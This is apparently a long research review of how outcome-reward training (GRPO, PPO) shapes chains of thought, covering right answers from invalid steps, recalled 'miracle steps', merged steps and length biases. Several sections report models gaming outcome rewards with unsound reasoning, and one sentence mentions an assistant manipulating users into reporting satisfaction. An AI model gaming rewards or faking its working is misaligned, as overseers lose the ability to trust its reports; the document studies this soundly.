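*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) screens out lucky guesses without a judge by counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the responses are right. A shortcut that reliably gives the right answer still passes this test, so the test can't establish that the reasoning is sound.

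### Right answers from wrong steps

Researchers were concerned about models reaching right answers through wrong steps before GRPO existed. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of teaching a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model to solve grade-school math problems. In one, the model imitated human solutions step by step. In the other, called expert iteration, it wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that reached the right answer, whatever their steps. Expert iteration rewards only the answer, though it is not a policy gradient method.

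The two models gave wrong final answers at similar rates (22.3% for the model trained to imitate human solutions and 23.5% for the model trained only on answers). Human raters also checked the solutions that had right answers, and found at least one mistake in 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the answer-trained model's. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The answer-trained model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get 12, the right answer.

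The study gives no figure for the answer-trained model's reasoning before training, so these numbers don't show that training on answers made the reasoning worse. When Uesato and colleagues added training on answers to the model that had first imitated human solutions, its final-answer errors fell from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its reasoning errors went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The view predicts only a small improvement in reasoning on grade-school problems, and a sample of 200 solutions per model could not detect one that small.

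The same study offers some support for the main premise. The researchers trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with whether the answers were correct only 77% of the time. Sound steps and right answers occurred together often enough that a model trained only on answers largely learned to check steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps usually make a right answer less likely. In other fields, bad behaviour can raise the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

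Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, replaced human raters with a program. They used iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of manatees in each salt marsh. Each problem comes with a record of which quantities depend on which. The program checks that every step uses the right quantities, that those quantities already have values, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the chain ends with the quantity the problem asks for. The researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, to imitate valid solutions of up to 15 operations and then tested them on longer problems. They didn't use reinforcement learning, so the study provides evidence about the premise but not about the effects of reinforcement learning.

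The paper's counts make it possible to calculate a and b directly:

| Operations in the problem | Right answers with an invalid chain | Right after a valid chain (a) | Right after an invalid chain (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 96% | 32% |
| 23 | 31.6% | 94% | 32% |

A valid chain made a right answer about 60 percentage points more likely at every length, so the premise holds comfortably even at 23 operations, where nearly a third of right answers followed invalid chains. That share grew because invalid chains rose from about 1% of all chains to 58%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore strongly favour sound reasoning even when shortcuts are common.

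The gap between a and b is only a rough guide to the gap under GRPO, which compares responses to the same problem. Some of the gap may arise because models produce more valid chains and more right answers on easier problems. On the other hand, invalid chains reach the right answer by luck unusually often in iGSM. Its arithmetic wraps round to 0 after 22, so different quantities often share a value, and a mistake disappears if a later step multiplies it by zero.

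Puduppully and colleagues also trained models to answer without a chain, and the results show how b changes with difficulty. The last column below, which is not from the paper, applies the formula above and assumes that half of a model's responses had the accuracy in the second column and half had the accuracy in the third.

| Operations | Accuracy with a chain | Accuracy without a chain | Advantage of writing the chain |
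|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 8 | 100% | 85% | +0.29 |
| 12 | 100% | 41% | +0.65 |
| 15 | 99% | 25% | +0.76 |

On problems of up to four operations, even models that had learned to write out the solution to a different problem got almost every answer right. An outcome reward therefore does not favor valid chains over invalid ones on these problems. Yu and colleagues similarly found that, on some puzzles, models did as well without reasoning as with it. The accuracies come from separately trained models, so they only approximate the difference between valid and invalid chains written by a single model.

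### Flawed reasoning during training

If the argument is right, flawed chains of reasoning should become rarer during training. Wen and colleagues saw this happen, but Ding, Zhang and colleagues did not in *FAPO* (2025). In three starting models, they found that 20% to 40% of responses with correct answers contained an invalid step. They then trained one 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems with a version of GRPO. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

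The theorem allows for this because it concerns the share of *all* responses that are sound. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while the flawed share of right answers stays at 30%, responses that are both sound and right rise from 28% to 49% of the total. Flawed right answers also rise, from 12% to 21%. Unless sound chains became rarer, unsound chains must have become more likely to reach the right answer. Wen and colleagues expected that rate, b, to fall as training removed false associations. The two runs used different starting models and different judges, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

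Ding and colleagues also tried scoring correct answers with flawed reasoning as wrong. Accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended higher. They conclude that shortcuts help a model early on, when it can't yet produce many sound solutions, but hold it back later.

Remembered answers can keep b high. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with an outcome reward. Human annotators sorted its flawed solutions with right answers into six types. In one type, which the researchers call miracle steps, the correct result appears after working that doesn't lead to it. When they made the model answer these problems with no working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, against 63% for the other types. Allowing 64 candidates makes this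 a lenient test, but few of these problems have answers that are easy to guess, and Mang and colleagues think the model had probably seen some of the problems in pretraining.

The theorem has a weakness when some unsound chains contain recalled answers, because it treats all unsound chains as one group with one average success rate. On the hard task in the illustration, unsound chains are right only 5% of the time on average. But if one in fifty of them contains a recalled answer that is right 95% of the time, those chains have an advantage of about +0.95, slightly more than sound chains have. Training would then reinforce the recalled answers while discouraging unsound reasoning in general.

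The argument also weakens on the hardest questions, because a large gap between a and b helps only if the model sometimes reasons soundly, and on these questions it almost never does. If all eight responses are unsound and one happens to be right, that response gets an advantage of about +2.65. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Among responses with right answers, the reasoning was better on questions that the model found easy from the start, and it stayed poor throughout training on a set of hard questions that the model failed to learn.

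### Better execution of familiar steps

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, studied which parts of reasoning improve. They separated planning (choosing the steps), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (catching errors), and measured the first two. They used GRPO to train three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on high-school competition problems. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each response with a list of the essential steps and counted the plan as good if the response included all of them. Among responses with good plans, it checked for mathematical or logical errors that had led to a wrong answer.

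Even the smallest model planned most problems correctly before training. At all three sizes, GRPO improved execution more than planning. It corrected basic errors of fact and logic, but not mistakes in more advanced high-school mathematics. The gains were largest on problems that the model already solved some of the time, and on the test set the trained model solved no problem that it could not solve before training. Before training, an irrelevant choice of word, such as "unit" instead of "block", could change a model's chance of finishing a solution correctly. Qin and colleagues suspect that training makes models less sensitive to such choices.

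This supports a modest version of the view, in which the reward makes a model more reliable at steps it can already perform. It is also some evidence against skipping, because a model that had learned to leave out essential steps should have scored worse on planning. But the execution score counts only errors that make the answer wrong, so it misses invalid steps that still lead to a correct answer.

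Two small studies examine the steps in solutions to grade-school problems more directly, and their results conflict. Both trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO and used GPT-4o to look for errors. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found that training made error-free working more common. On problems that only the trained model got right, about 85% of its solutions contained no detected error. On problems that both versions got right, up to 96% of the trained model's solutions had none, a higher share than for the starting model. But GPT-4o correctly classified only 57.8% of a set of human-labelled solutions, and Samineni and colleagues stress that steps without obvious errors may still not form a valid solution.

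Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, report that 56% of the untrained model's reasoning chains were valid, compared with 40% after training with an outcome reward. They scored only 45 questions, so the difference is seven chains. They also describe the untrained model as answering without a chain of thought, which makes its validity score hard to interpret.

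## The view that training merges steps into larger valid ones

A chain of thought can also get shorter because the model has become better at the task. Someone who has solved hundreds of equations may correctly go from 3x + 4 = 19 to x = 5 in a single line. On this view, reinforcement learning can lead a model to combine steps in a similar way. A reader then sees fewer lines but can still check each one.

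The view does not apply to every short chain, because a merged step has to produce a result. When Yu and colleagues' model listed the operations on a grid without writing down the resulting grid, it did not merge those operations into a larger step.

Psychologists distinguish *overt* skipping, in which a person leaves a step off the page but still does it mentally, from *covert* skipping, in which the person no longer does the step at all. In *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, Blessing and Dronek (2006) looked for covert skipping in 26 students, who each solved 96 problems in an invented version of algebra. Half the students had to leave out the middle line from the start, and the other half only after 48 problems. At intervals, all of them judged whether one line followed from another, sometimes with a line missing in between. The late starters fell further behind on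 the pairs with a missing line, which suggests that they never merged the two steps. Being good at the single steps was apparently not enough. If models are similar, practice alone may not lead them to merge steps, and something has to make shorter working worthwhile.

### Teaching a model to take fewer steps

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, that models can merge steps. They assumed that models, unlike people, have no motive to save effort, so they used training to encourage shorter solutions. They first trained two small models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-mini (3.8 billion), on full solutions, with an instruction that gave the number of steps. Then they asked for solutions one or two steps shorter. They kept the short solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the full ones, and trained again, for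 five rounds in all. Finally, they trained a model on the mixture without instructions about length, to test whether it would skip steps without being asked.

It did, with almost no loss of accuracy. These are the results for Llama 2 on problems of the same size as the training problems:

| Task | Average steps, full solutions only | Average steps, after five rounds | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
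| Algebra with invented symbols | 3.19 | 2.43 | 99.9%, 99.8% |
| Adding numbers of up to three digits | 2.86 | 1.46 | 100%, 99.2% |
| Following a list of turns | 7.01 | 6.45 | 100%, 100% |

One solution to the addition problem 3909 + 641 contains a merged step. The model first adds the last digits, 9 + 1 = 10, and carries 1. It then adds two columns at once, 90 + 64 + 1 = 155, writes down 55 and carries 1. Finally, it adds 3 + 1 = 4 and gets 4550. Another solution, which used one digit per step, misaligned the digits and gave 1031 as the answer.

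The models needed a lot of help to shorten their working. On addition and turns, Llama 2 almost never did so when asked, so Liu and colleagues had to write some shortened examples themselves, which for addition meant merging two single-digit steps. The algebra task needed no such examples, but only 8% of the model's first attempts to save one step reached the right answer. By the end, over 90% of its shortened solutions were correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the average number of steps fell only from 4.23 to 4.08, and the shortened solutions often had errors in the middle. The filter checked only length and the final answer, so it could let such solutions through.

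It is less clear whether merged steps remain accurate on unfamiliar problems. Llama 2's accuracy on additions where one number had four to seven digits rose from almost zero to 14% after the five rounds. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect on a different task. Its transformers read a list of numbers and kept a running total that wrapped round like the hours on a clock. The researchers first taught them to write every intermediate total, then removed the totals from the training examples a few at a time. As they removed more totals, accuracy fell on lists from a different distribution than the training lists.

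This may be partly because only Liu and colleagues kept the full solutions in the training mixture throughout. When they trained phi-3-mini on the shortened algebra solutions alone, its accuracy on moderately larger problems was 94% instead of 99%.

Tsilivis and colleagues also found that removing steps worked better in wide networks than in deep ones with the same number of parameters. If the network carried out the old steps in successive layers, depth should have helped more. A network that has learned to give the result of several steps may therefore compute it by a different method that is less reliable on unusual inputs.

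### A task in which a program can judge every move

Neither of these studies used reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues used it in their string-shortening task, where a program can classify every move the model writes.

The task has an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter has one, two or three possible expansions, each a string of two to six letters, and no two letters share an expansion. Contraction reverses this, so if "c" can expand to "ae", then "ae" can only contract to "c". To make a problem, a program starts with one letter, the target, and expands it repeatedly. The model has to contract the resulting string back to the target. For each move, it writes the string before, the action, and the string after.

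Suppose the rules contract "ae" to "c", "bc" to "a" and "dff" to "b". The program then sorts moves as follows:

| Kind of move | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | bae → bc | One rule |
| Macro | bae → a | Two rules in sequence: "ae" becomes "c", then "bc" becomes "a" |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | Two rules at once on separate parts of the string |
| Spurious | bae → b | No combination of rules gives this result |

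Macro and parallel moves are merged steps, and spurious moves are invalid ones. Sorting moves this way shows only whether they are valid, so it can't detect reasoning the model didn't rely on.

The reward does not depend on this sorting. A response scores 1 if it is a properly written series of moves, each starting from the string where the last one ended, and the final string is the target. Otherwise it scores 0. A response with a spurious move in the middle can therefore receive the full reward, just as the chain with 41 × 30 = 1240 could.

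The model can write at most 256 tokens, and this limit defines the difficulty of a problem. A solution made only of primitive moves fits within the limit in 60% of the training problems, is one move too long in 20%, and is two moves too long in the remaining 20%.

A small example from the paper uses a limit of three moves instead of 256 tokens. The string is "bbimrgdg" and the target is "b". With primitive moves, the model contracts "imr" to "q", "gd" to "j", "bb" to "s", and then "sqjg" to "b", which takes four moves. A model that contracts "imr" and "gd" in one parallel move needs only three. It could also replace the last two moves with a macro move from "bbqjg" to "b".

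### Merged moves appear late in training

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random sequences of primitive expansions and contractions. The sequences contained no merged moves and had no target. They then trained the model with GRPO, using four responses per problem.

At first, the model's successful solutions consisted mainly of primitive contractions, and training made it better at these. Macro moves became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive moves at about iteration 12,500. Parallel moves emerged later still. The model discovered new macro moves fastest around iteration 10,000, and by the end most of the macro moves in its solutions had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. So it had built up a stock of merged moves that it could reuse, much as a mathematician reuses a lemma.

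These moves let the model solve problems it could not solve before. On 80 new problems that were too long for primitive moves, the starting model solved only 14 with 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in those groups within 16 attempts. This is evidence that such training does more than make a model's existing solutions more frequent, at least for a small model whose entire training history is known.

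The researchers compared GRPO with *rejection fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate its own rewarded responses, much like Uesato and colleagues' expert iteration. Both methods used the same problems, reward and number of responses. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems.

The fine-tuned model tried new moves, but most of its non-primitive moves were spurious, and this share stayed high throughout training. The GRPO model produced far fewer spurious moves and many more macro and parallel ones. More exploration therefore can't explain the GRPO model's advantage. The model was better at keeping valid moves and dropping spurious ones, even though the reward never distinguished between them.

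### Why failed responses help to remove false moves

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this difference with a short derivation. Suppose a model writes G responses to one problem, and n of them are right. With a reward of 1 or 0, GRPO gives these advantages:

each right response: √((G − n)/n)

each wrong response: −√(n/(G − n))

Now take some particular move, which appears in k₊ of the right responses and k₋ of the wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all the responses that contain it gives the net push on that move:

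k₊ × √((G − n)/n) − k₋ × √(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n))

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both right and wrong answers. The sign therefore depends only on the bracket, the share of right responses that contain the move minus the share of wrong responses that contain it. GRPO makes a move more common if it appears in a larger share of right responses than wrong ones on the same problem, and less common if the reverse is true.

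In the earlier group of eight responses, the five right ones each had an advantage of about +0.77, and the three wrong ones each had about −1.29. Suppose a spurious move appears in two right responses and two wrong ones. The advantages of those four responses sum to 2 × 0.77 − 2 × 1.29, or about −1.03, so training discourages the move even though two of the responses were rewarded. If a macro move appears in three right responses and one wrong one, the sum is about +1.03, so training encourages it.

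Rejection fine-tuning discards the three wrong responses, so no failures count against the spurious move. The model learns to imitate the five right responses in full, including the two that contain the move. This may also help explain why human raters found mistakes in about a fifth of the solutions that reached the right answer from Uesato and colleagues' answer-trained model.

The derivation leaves out some parts of the algorithm, such as the limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited responses and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction, because making the successful responses more likely makes everything else less likely, including moves found mostly in failures. The methods differ in practice because training uses only a few responses at a time.

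The argument also depends on false moves being more common in failures than in successes. If they aren't, which is possible, GRPO would not tend to remove them. Ding and colleagues' model was also trained with a version of GRPO, and about 30% of its right answers still had flawed reasoning at the end of training.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the model can see the target in the string task, which affects how often a false move leads to failure. In the main description of the task, the model sees only the string, but in the appendices it also sees the target letter. If it sees the target, it could earn the full reward with a single false move from the string straight to that letter, so the scarcity of false moves would be striking. If it doesn't, a false move will usually lead to the wrong letter, and the reward will discourage it. The result would then be less relevant to simple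 arithmetic, where a model may already know the answer and can reach it through incorrect steps.

### What the model has to learn first

GRPO did not produce merged moves from every starting model. The researchers varied the pretraining by changing a weight that made the program generating the training sequences more likely to pick contractions. For example, if a string allows three expansions and one contraction, the program picks the contraction 25% of the time with a weight of 1 and 57% of the time with a weight of 4, the value in the main experiment.

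A higher weight gives the model more contractions overall and more of them in a row. To separate these effects, the researchers generated another set of sequences with about as many contractions as a weight of 2 gives, but with fewer in a row.

With a low weight, the later reinforcement learning never reliably led to macro or parallel moves. Higher weights made these moves appear earlier and more often. The model from the control set behaved like one with a weight of 1, even though it had seen about as many contractions as the model with a weight of 2. So the starting model needed to have seen contractions follow one another, in addition to practicing single contractions. This resembles the case of the students who were good at the single steps but didn't merge them.

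Other experiments have tested whether reinforcement learning can combine skills, though they measure success on new problems and not the number of written lines. *Select and Improve* (2026) also reports that the outcome depends on the starting model. In its experiments, a model had to solve several small algebra problems in order and pass each result to the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a lot if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only single problems, even though the model could solve those.

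*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that a model that had learned the component skills separately found new combinations of them during reinforcement learning. A model that had memorised combined solutions gained less, and its starting version matched it within 32 attempts per problem. The paper differs from *Select and Improve* on whether the starting model needs examples of skills in combination. The control experiment with strings fits *Select and Improve* better, since single contractions alone didn't lead to merging.

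Pretrained language models have usually seen many combinations already. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used the number game Countdown and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The researchers removed every training puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or was a four-number extension of that form. The model still learned to use the pattern, first with three numbers and then with four. The starting model could write such expressions, but very rarely did so on puzzles where they were correct. The training seems to have taught it when to use a pattern it could already produce.

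### Simplifying logic circuits

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their main experiment with Qwen3-4B, a real language model with 4 billion parameters. The task was to simplify circuits made of logical operations such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. "B XOR B" is therefore always false, and "A XOR false" is the same as A. To simplify "A XOR (B XOR B)", a model working in primitive steps would write two lines, one for each operation, while a model using a merged step would write A directly.

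The researchers took several precautions to keep the model from relying on what it had learned before the experiment. They replaced names such as XOR with meaningless symbols and changed the variable names in every problem, so the model couldn't reuse a merged step as a fixed string of text. Supervised training then taught the model what the symbols meant and how to remove one operation at a time, but included none of the merged steps that the researchers later analysed. They then trained the model using GRPO, with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens.

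They tested the model on 40 new circuits at each level of difficulty. A circuit counted as solved only if at least one of 16 attempts reached the right answer with every step valid:

| Lines that the model had to save | Circuits solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 of 40 |
| 2 | 20 of 40 |
| 3 | 6 of 40 |
| 4 | 4 of 40 |

At every level, the program that checked the steps found them valid in every circuit the model solved. This is good evidence that an outcome reward can lead a pretrained model to merge steps without also teaching it to fake them. But the model saved one or two lines far more often than three or four.

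The merged steps also did not extend to every kind of simplification:

| Merged step | Necessary during reinforcement learning | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three steps, the part in brackets is always true or always false, so the model can drop it. The third uses this idea in a combination that the training problems did not require, so the model had learned something more general than two fixed patterns. In the last step, X AND Y isn't constant, so the step relies on a different idea. The model never used this step, although X is always the right simplification.

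### The token limit made merging necessary

The main weakness of both experiments is that many of the problems could not be solved within the token limit without merging. In a string problem whose primitive solution is one move too long, a model that writes only primitive moves runs out of tokens before it reaches the target and gets no reward. In the earlier formula for the average advantage of a step, (1 − w)(a − c), the chance of being right without a merged move, c, is then zero, so any merged move that sometimes leads to the target has a positive advantage.

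On the 60% of training problems that did fit, a model could earn the reward whether or not it merged steps. Merging would have an advantage there only if it made the answer more reliable. It could make the answer more or less reliable, because there are fewer moves to get wrong but each merged move is harder to get right. Abdulsalam and colleagues don't count merged moves separately for easy and hard problems, so we can't tell whether the model carried the habit over from the hard problems or kept writing out the easy ones in full. Their results therefore show that an outcome reward can produce valid merged steps under a tight limit, but not that models merge steps when they have room to write them out.

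The same kind of reward can make responses longer when there is room. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to determine whether a string of 50 binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A quarter of the training examples gave the running result after every digit, and the rest gave only the answer. After this first stage, the model wrote out the steps about a quarter of the time and answered correctly when it did. Otherwise it guessed. Reinforcement learning quickly raised the model's accuracy from chance to 100%, and the model's usual response grew from one result to 50.

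This follows from the formula. With w = 0.25, a = 1 and c = 0.5, the average advantage is +0.375 for responses with steps and about −0.125 for bare answers, before GRPO's division by the standard deviation. But the short responses here were guesses, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model could choose between full working and an equally reliable merged step, as it often can on simple tasks.

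Training on ordinary tasks usually has a token limit too. Yu and colleagues, for example, allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning per puzzle. The working for 41 × 31 uses a tiny part of that, so the limit doesn't favor shortening it. If models still merge steps on such problems, something else must cause it, such as an explicit length penalty or the way the training algorithm treats long and short responses.

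## Whether the training algorithm itself favours fewer steps

An outcome reward is a single number for a whole response, which the training algorithm has to turn into an update for every token. Two right answers, one with 50 tokens of working and one with 200, earn the same reward but can change the model by different amounts. The algorithm could therefore shorten or lengthen chains of thought even when the reward doesn't mention length. Fatemi and colleagues argue that training on right answers pushes a model towards shorter responses and training on wrong answers pushes it towards longer ones.

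### How PPO treats length

PPO's value function predicts the reward after every token. Let δ be the change in this prediction from one token to the next. For the last token, δ is the actual reward minus the last prediction, which Fatemi and colleagues call R. The advantage of token t is then

advantage of token t = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the credit for a later event reaches. With λ = 1, all the changes count in full and add up to the final reward minus the current prediction, which is the simple variant described earlier. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, the token 20 places before the end gets 36% of R, and the token 100 places before the end gets 0.6%.

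Added up over the whole response, these shares come to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20 times R, however long the response is. PPO software usually averages over the T tokens of the response, so a longer response dilutes the same total:

average advantage ≈ R / (T(1 − λ)) if λ is below 1

average advantage ≈ R if λ = 1

With λ = 0.95 and R = 1, the average is about 0.37 for a response of 50 tokens and 0.10 for one of 200. If the answer is wrong and R = −1, the averages are −0.37 and −0.10, so the longer response is penalised less. With λ = 1, the formula favours neither length, but Fatemi and colleagues show that errors in the value function then grow with length and can make training slow or unstable.

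They tested the prediction for wrong answers on four olympiad problems that their model never solved. Every response received a reward of −0.5, and the responses grew longer during training as the loss (the quantity that training minimises) fell.

The theorem depends on several assumptions, including the averaging over tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked five open-source versions of PPO and found that all of them divide by the length of the response, although the PPO formula doesn't call for it. Without that division, the first line above becomes R/(1 − λ), which doesn't depend on length.

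The theorem also assumes that the value function's predictions change very little from token to token. As the response gets longer, the main term shrinks, but the possible error from these changes doesn't. For R = 1, the theorem guarantees its conclusion only if no change exceeds about 0.02 in a response of 50 tokens, or 0.0002 in one of 5,000. A value function that detected the false line 41 × 30 = 1240 would change its prediction by far more than that.

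The theorem also describes the average push on a response, not the push on a particular choice within it. With λ = 0.95, almost none of R reaches the first token of a 200-token response. If a model decides at the start whether to write out its working, training on that decision depends mainly on the value function's predictions. R directly affects mainly the last few dozen tokens, where the model decides whether to stop.

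### The dispute over GRPO

By the formula given earlier, if 7 of 8 responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of √(1/7) and the wrong one gets −√7. The original version of GRPO then divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens:

| Response | Advantage | Per token, 50 tokens | Per token, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.378 | +0.0076 | +0.0019 |
| Wrong | −2.646 | −0.0529 | −0.0132 |

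Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a length bias in which short right responses get larger updates per token than long ones, and long wrong responses get smaller penalties per token than short ones. Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides each response's loss by a constant instead of by the response's length, and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If training includes no penalty for drifting from the starting model, as they assume, the average update then follows the expected reward, and length matters only if it changes the chance of a right answer.

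Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response also has more tokens to add up. In the table, the two correct responses get the same total of about 0.38 (50 × 0.0076 and 200 × 0.0019). Fatemi and colleagues offer two other arguments for why length matters.

One argument is that training makes the token that ends a response more likely after a right answer and less likely after a wrong one. This argument holds the earlier tokens fixed. But training on a wrong response also makes those tokens less likely, including the ones where the model continued instead of stopping, so the net effect on length is less certain.

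The other argument compares two correct responses that differ from the first token onwards. If the model was equally likely to begin either one, and neither update has reached GRPO's limit, the first token of the shorter response generally gets the larger update. The proof includes the ratio of the two lengths because GRPO divides by response length. For responses of 50 and 200 tokens, the table gives the same fourfold difference.

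The two papers therefore disagree more about whether to change GRPO than about what it does. Liu, Chen and colleagues want to remove the effect, while Fatemi and colleagues want to use it to make models concise. Fatemi and colleagues also warn that removing the division would make the loss thousands of times larger, but dividing by a constant instead avoids most of this increase.

### Which text the division removes

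The fourfold difference applies only to responses that turn out to be right. Short responses can also be wrong, and then they get the larger penalty. Suppose that at some point in a response, the model can finish with a total length of either S or L tokens, where S is shorter, and that its chance c of being right is the same either way. Let μ be the model's average accuracy on the question and σ the standard deviation of its rewards. The net push per token towards the shorter ending is then roughly

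((c − μ) / σ) × (1/S − 1/L)

Neither paper gives this formula, but it follows from averaging the pushes in the table, if one ignores the limit on each update.

At the start of a response, c equals μ, and the push is zero. With 7 right answers in 8, seven pushes of +0.0076 cancel one of −0.0529. On balance, the division therefore doesn't favour a shortcut over equally accurate full working. If one is more accurate, training still favours that one, and the division changes only how fast.

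Once the model has found that 41 × 31 = 1271, its chance of being right is close to 1, which is above the average, so the push favours stopping over checking the sum again. If the model has gone wrong and is unlikely to recover, the push favours carrying on. On easy tasks, the division should therefore mostly remove text after the solution. It could also remove a late step, such as writing out 1230 + 41, if the model would almost certainly get the answer right without it.

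The cancellation at the start of a response requires wrong responses to keep their full weight. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, once with GRPO and once with a variant called GSPO, on the same data and with the same reward. Responses grew longer with GRPO but collapsed in length with GSPO. Both methods divide by length, but GSPO's limit on updates discards more of the wrong responses than of the right ones. The right responses then outweigh the wrong ones, so the preference for short right responses no longer cancels out.

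When Liu, Yin and colleagues undid the division by multiplying each response's contribution by its length, the collapse stopped. The same change made responses about 1.5 times as long in two text-only models. Both algorithms had the same small reward penalty for responses close to the maximum length. These results are good evidence that an algorithm can shorten responses by itself. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data also prevented the collapse, so the outcome depends on the tasks too.

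Standard GRPO has not shortened correct responses on simple arithmetic. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Its correct responses became slightly longer during training, while its wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer. Training the model to imitate only its own correct responses instead left their length about the same.

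*An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares GRPO with a new algorithm on grade-school problems. The same starting model typically wrote 200 to 500 tokens with GRPO but settled at about 120 to 180 with the new algorithm, which was at least as accurate. The choice of algorithm clearly affects length on simple problems.

The division by length also can't explain much of the vague reasoning that Yu and colleagues found on their puzzles, because they got very similar chains when they checked with Dr. GRPO.

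### Why GRPO can stall on easy tasks

If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its responses are independent, all eight responses in a group will be correct about 78% of the time (0.97⁸). The reward produces no update from such a group. The share of these groups is 17% at 80% accuracy and 92% at 99% accuracy. These shares are higher if the mistakes are concentrated on a few questions.

Most of the remaining groups have exactly one wrong response, whose advantage of −2.65 is seven times as large in magnitude as that of each right response. On an easy task, then, the model learns mainly from comparing a rare mistake with seven right responses. Training discourages skipping steps if the model made the mistake by skipping one, but it discourages writing out the working if the model slipped while doing so.

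The right responses in these groups also get more credit than the model's long-run accuracy would justify. Each gets an advantage of 0.378, but at 97% accuracy, it would get only 0.18 if the group had an unlimited number of responses. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, among the groups that produce an update, GRPO overestimates the advantage of right responses whenever a question is easy enough.

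Many versions of GRPO also include a KL penalty, which increases as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. When all eight answers are right, this penalty is the only thing left to train on, and it pulls the model back towards the starting model's behaviour. It therefore helps to preserve that behaviour whether the starting model wrote out its steps or usually gave bare answers.

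Fatemi and colleagues saw training stall in this way on eight competition problems. Once the model solved all of them consistently, its responses stopped getting shorter. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a translation experiment, also found that the penalty limited changes in length. Without it, responses first got shorter and then tended to get longer.

One result from Fatemi and colleagues doesn't fit this account. They used GRPO on four problems that the model never solved, so the reward again produced no update. Responses still quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, although the plot's caption refers only to the minimum length. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that this happened because short responses incur a smaller penalty. But a model that hasn't yet changed has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible, so something else must have started the decline. The collapse shows that very short responses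 can be a sign of failed training.

Some researchers, including Liu, Chen and colleagues, leave out the penalty. Groups with only right answers then have no effect, so a model that already solves nearly every problem will keep most of its existing behaviour.

PPO does not compare responses within a group, so it can still produce an update when all eight answers are right. Fatemi and colleagues therefore prefer it for making models concise. But the size of that update depends on R, the gap between the reward and the value function's last prediction, which would be zero if the prediction were exact. Fatemi and colleagues argue that in practice the value function keeps underestimating the reward for right answers, because training also limits how quickly its predictions change.

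### Two experiments with shorter responses

Fatemi and colleagues tested PPO on a model that already wrote very long responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on only eight problems from the hardest level of MATH, for fewer than 60 steps, with λ = 0.95. The effect carried over to problems it hadn't trained on:

| Test | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Accuracy before and after |
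|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2%, 81.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6%, 69.4% |
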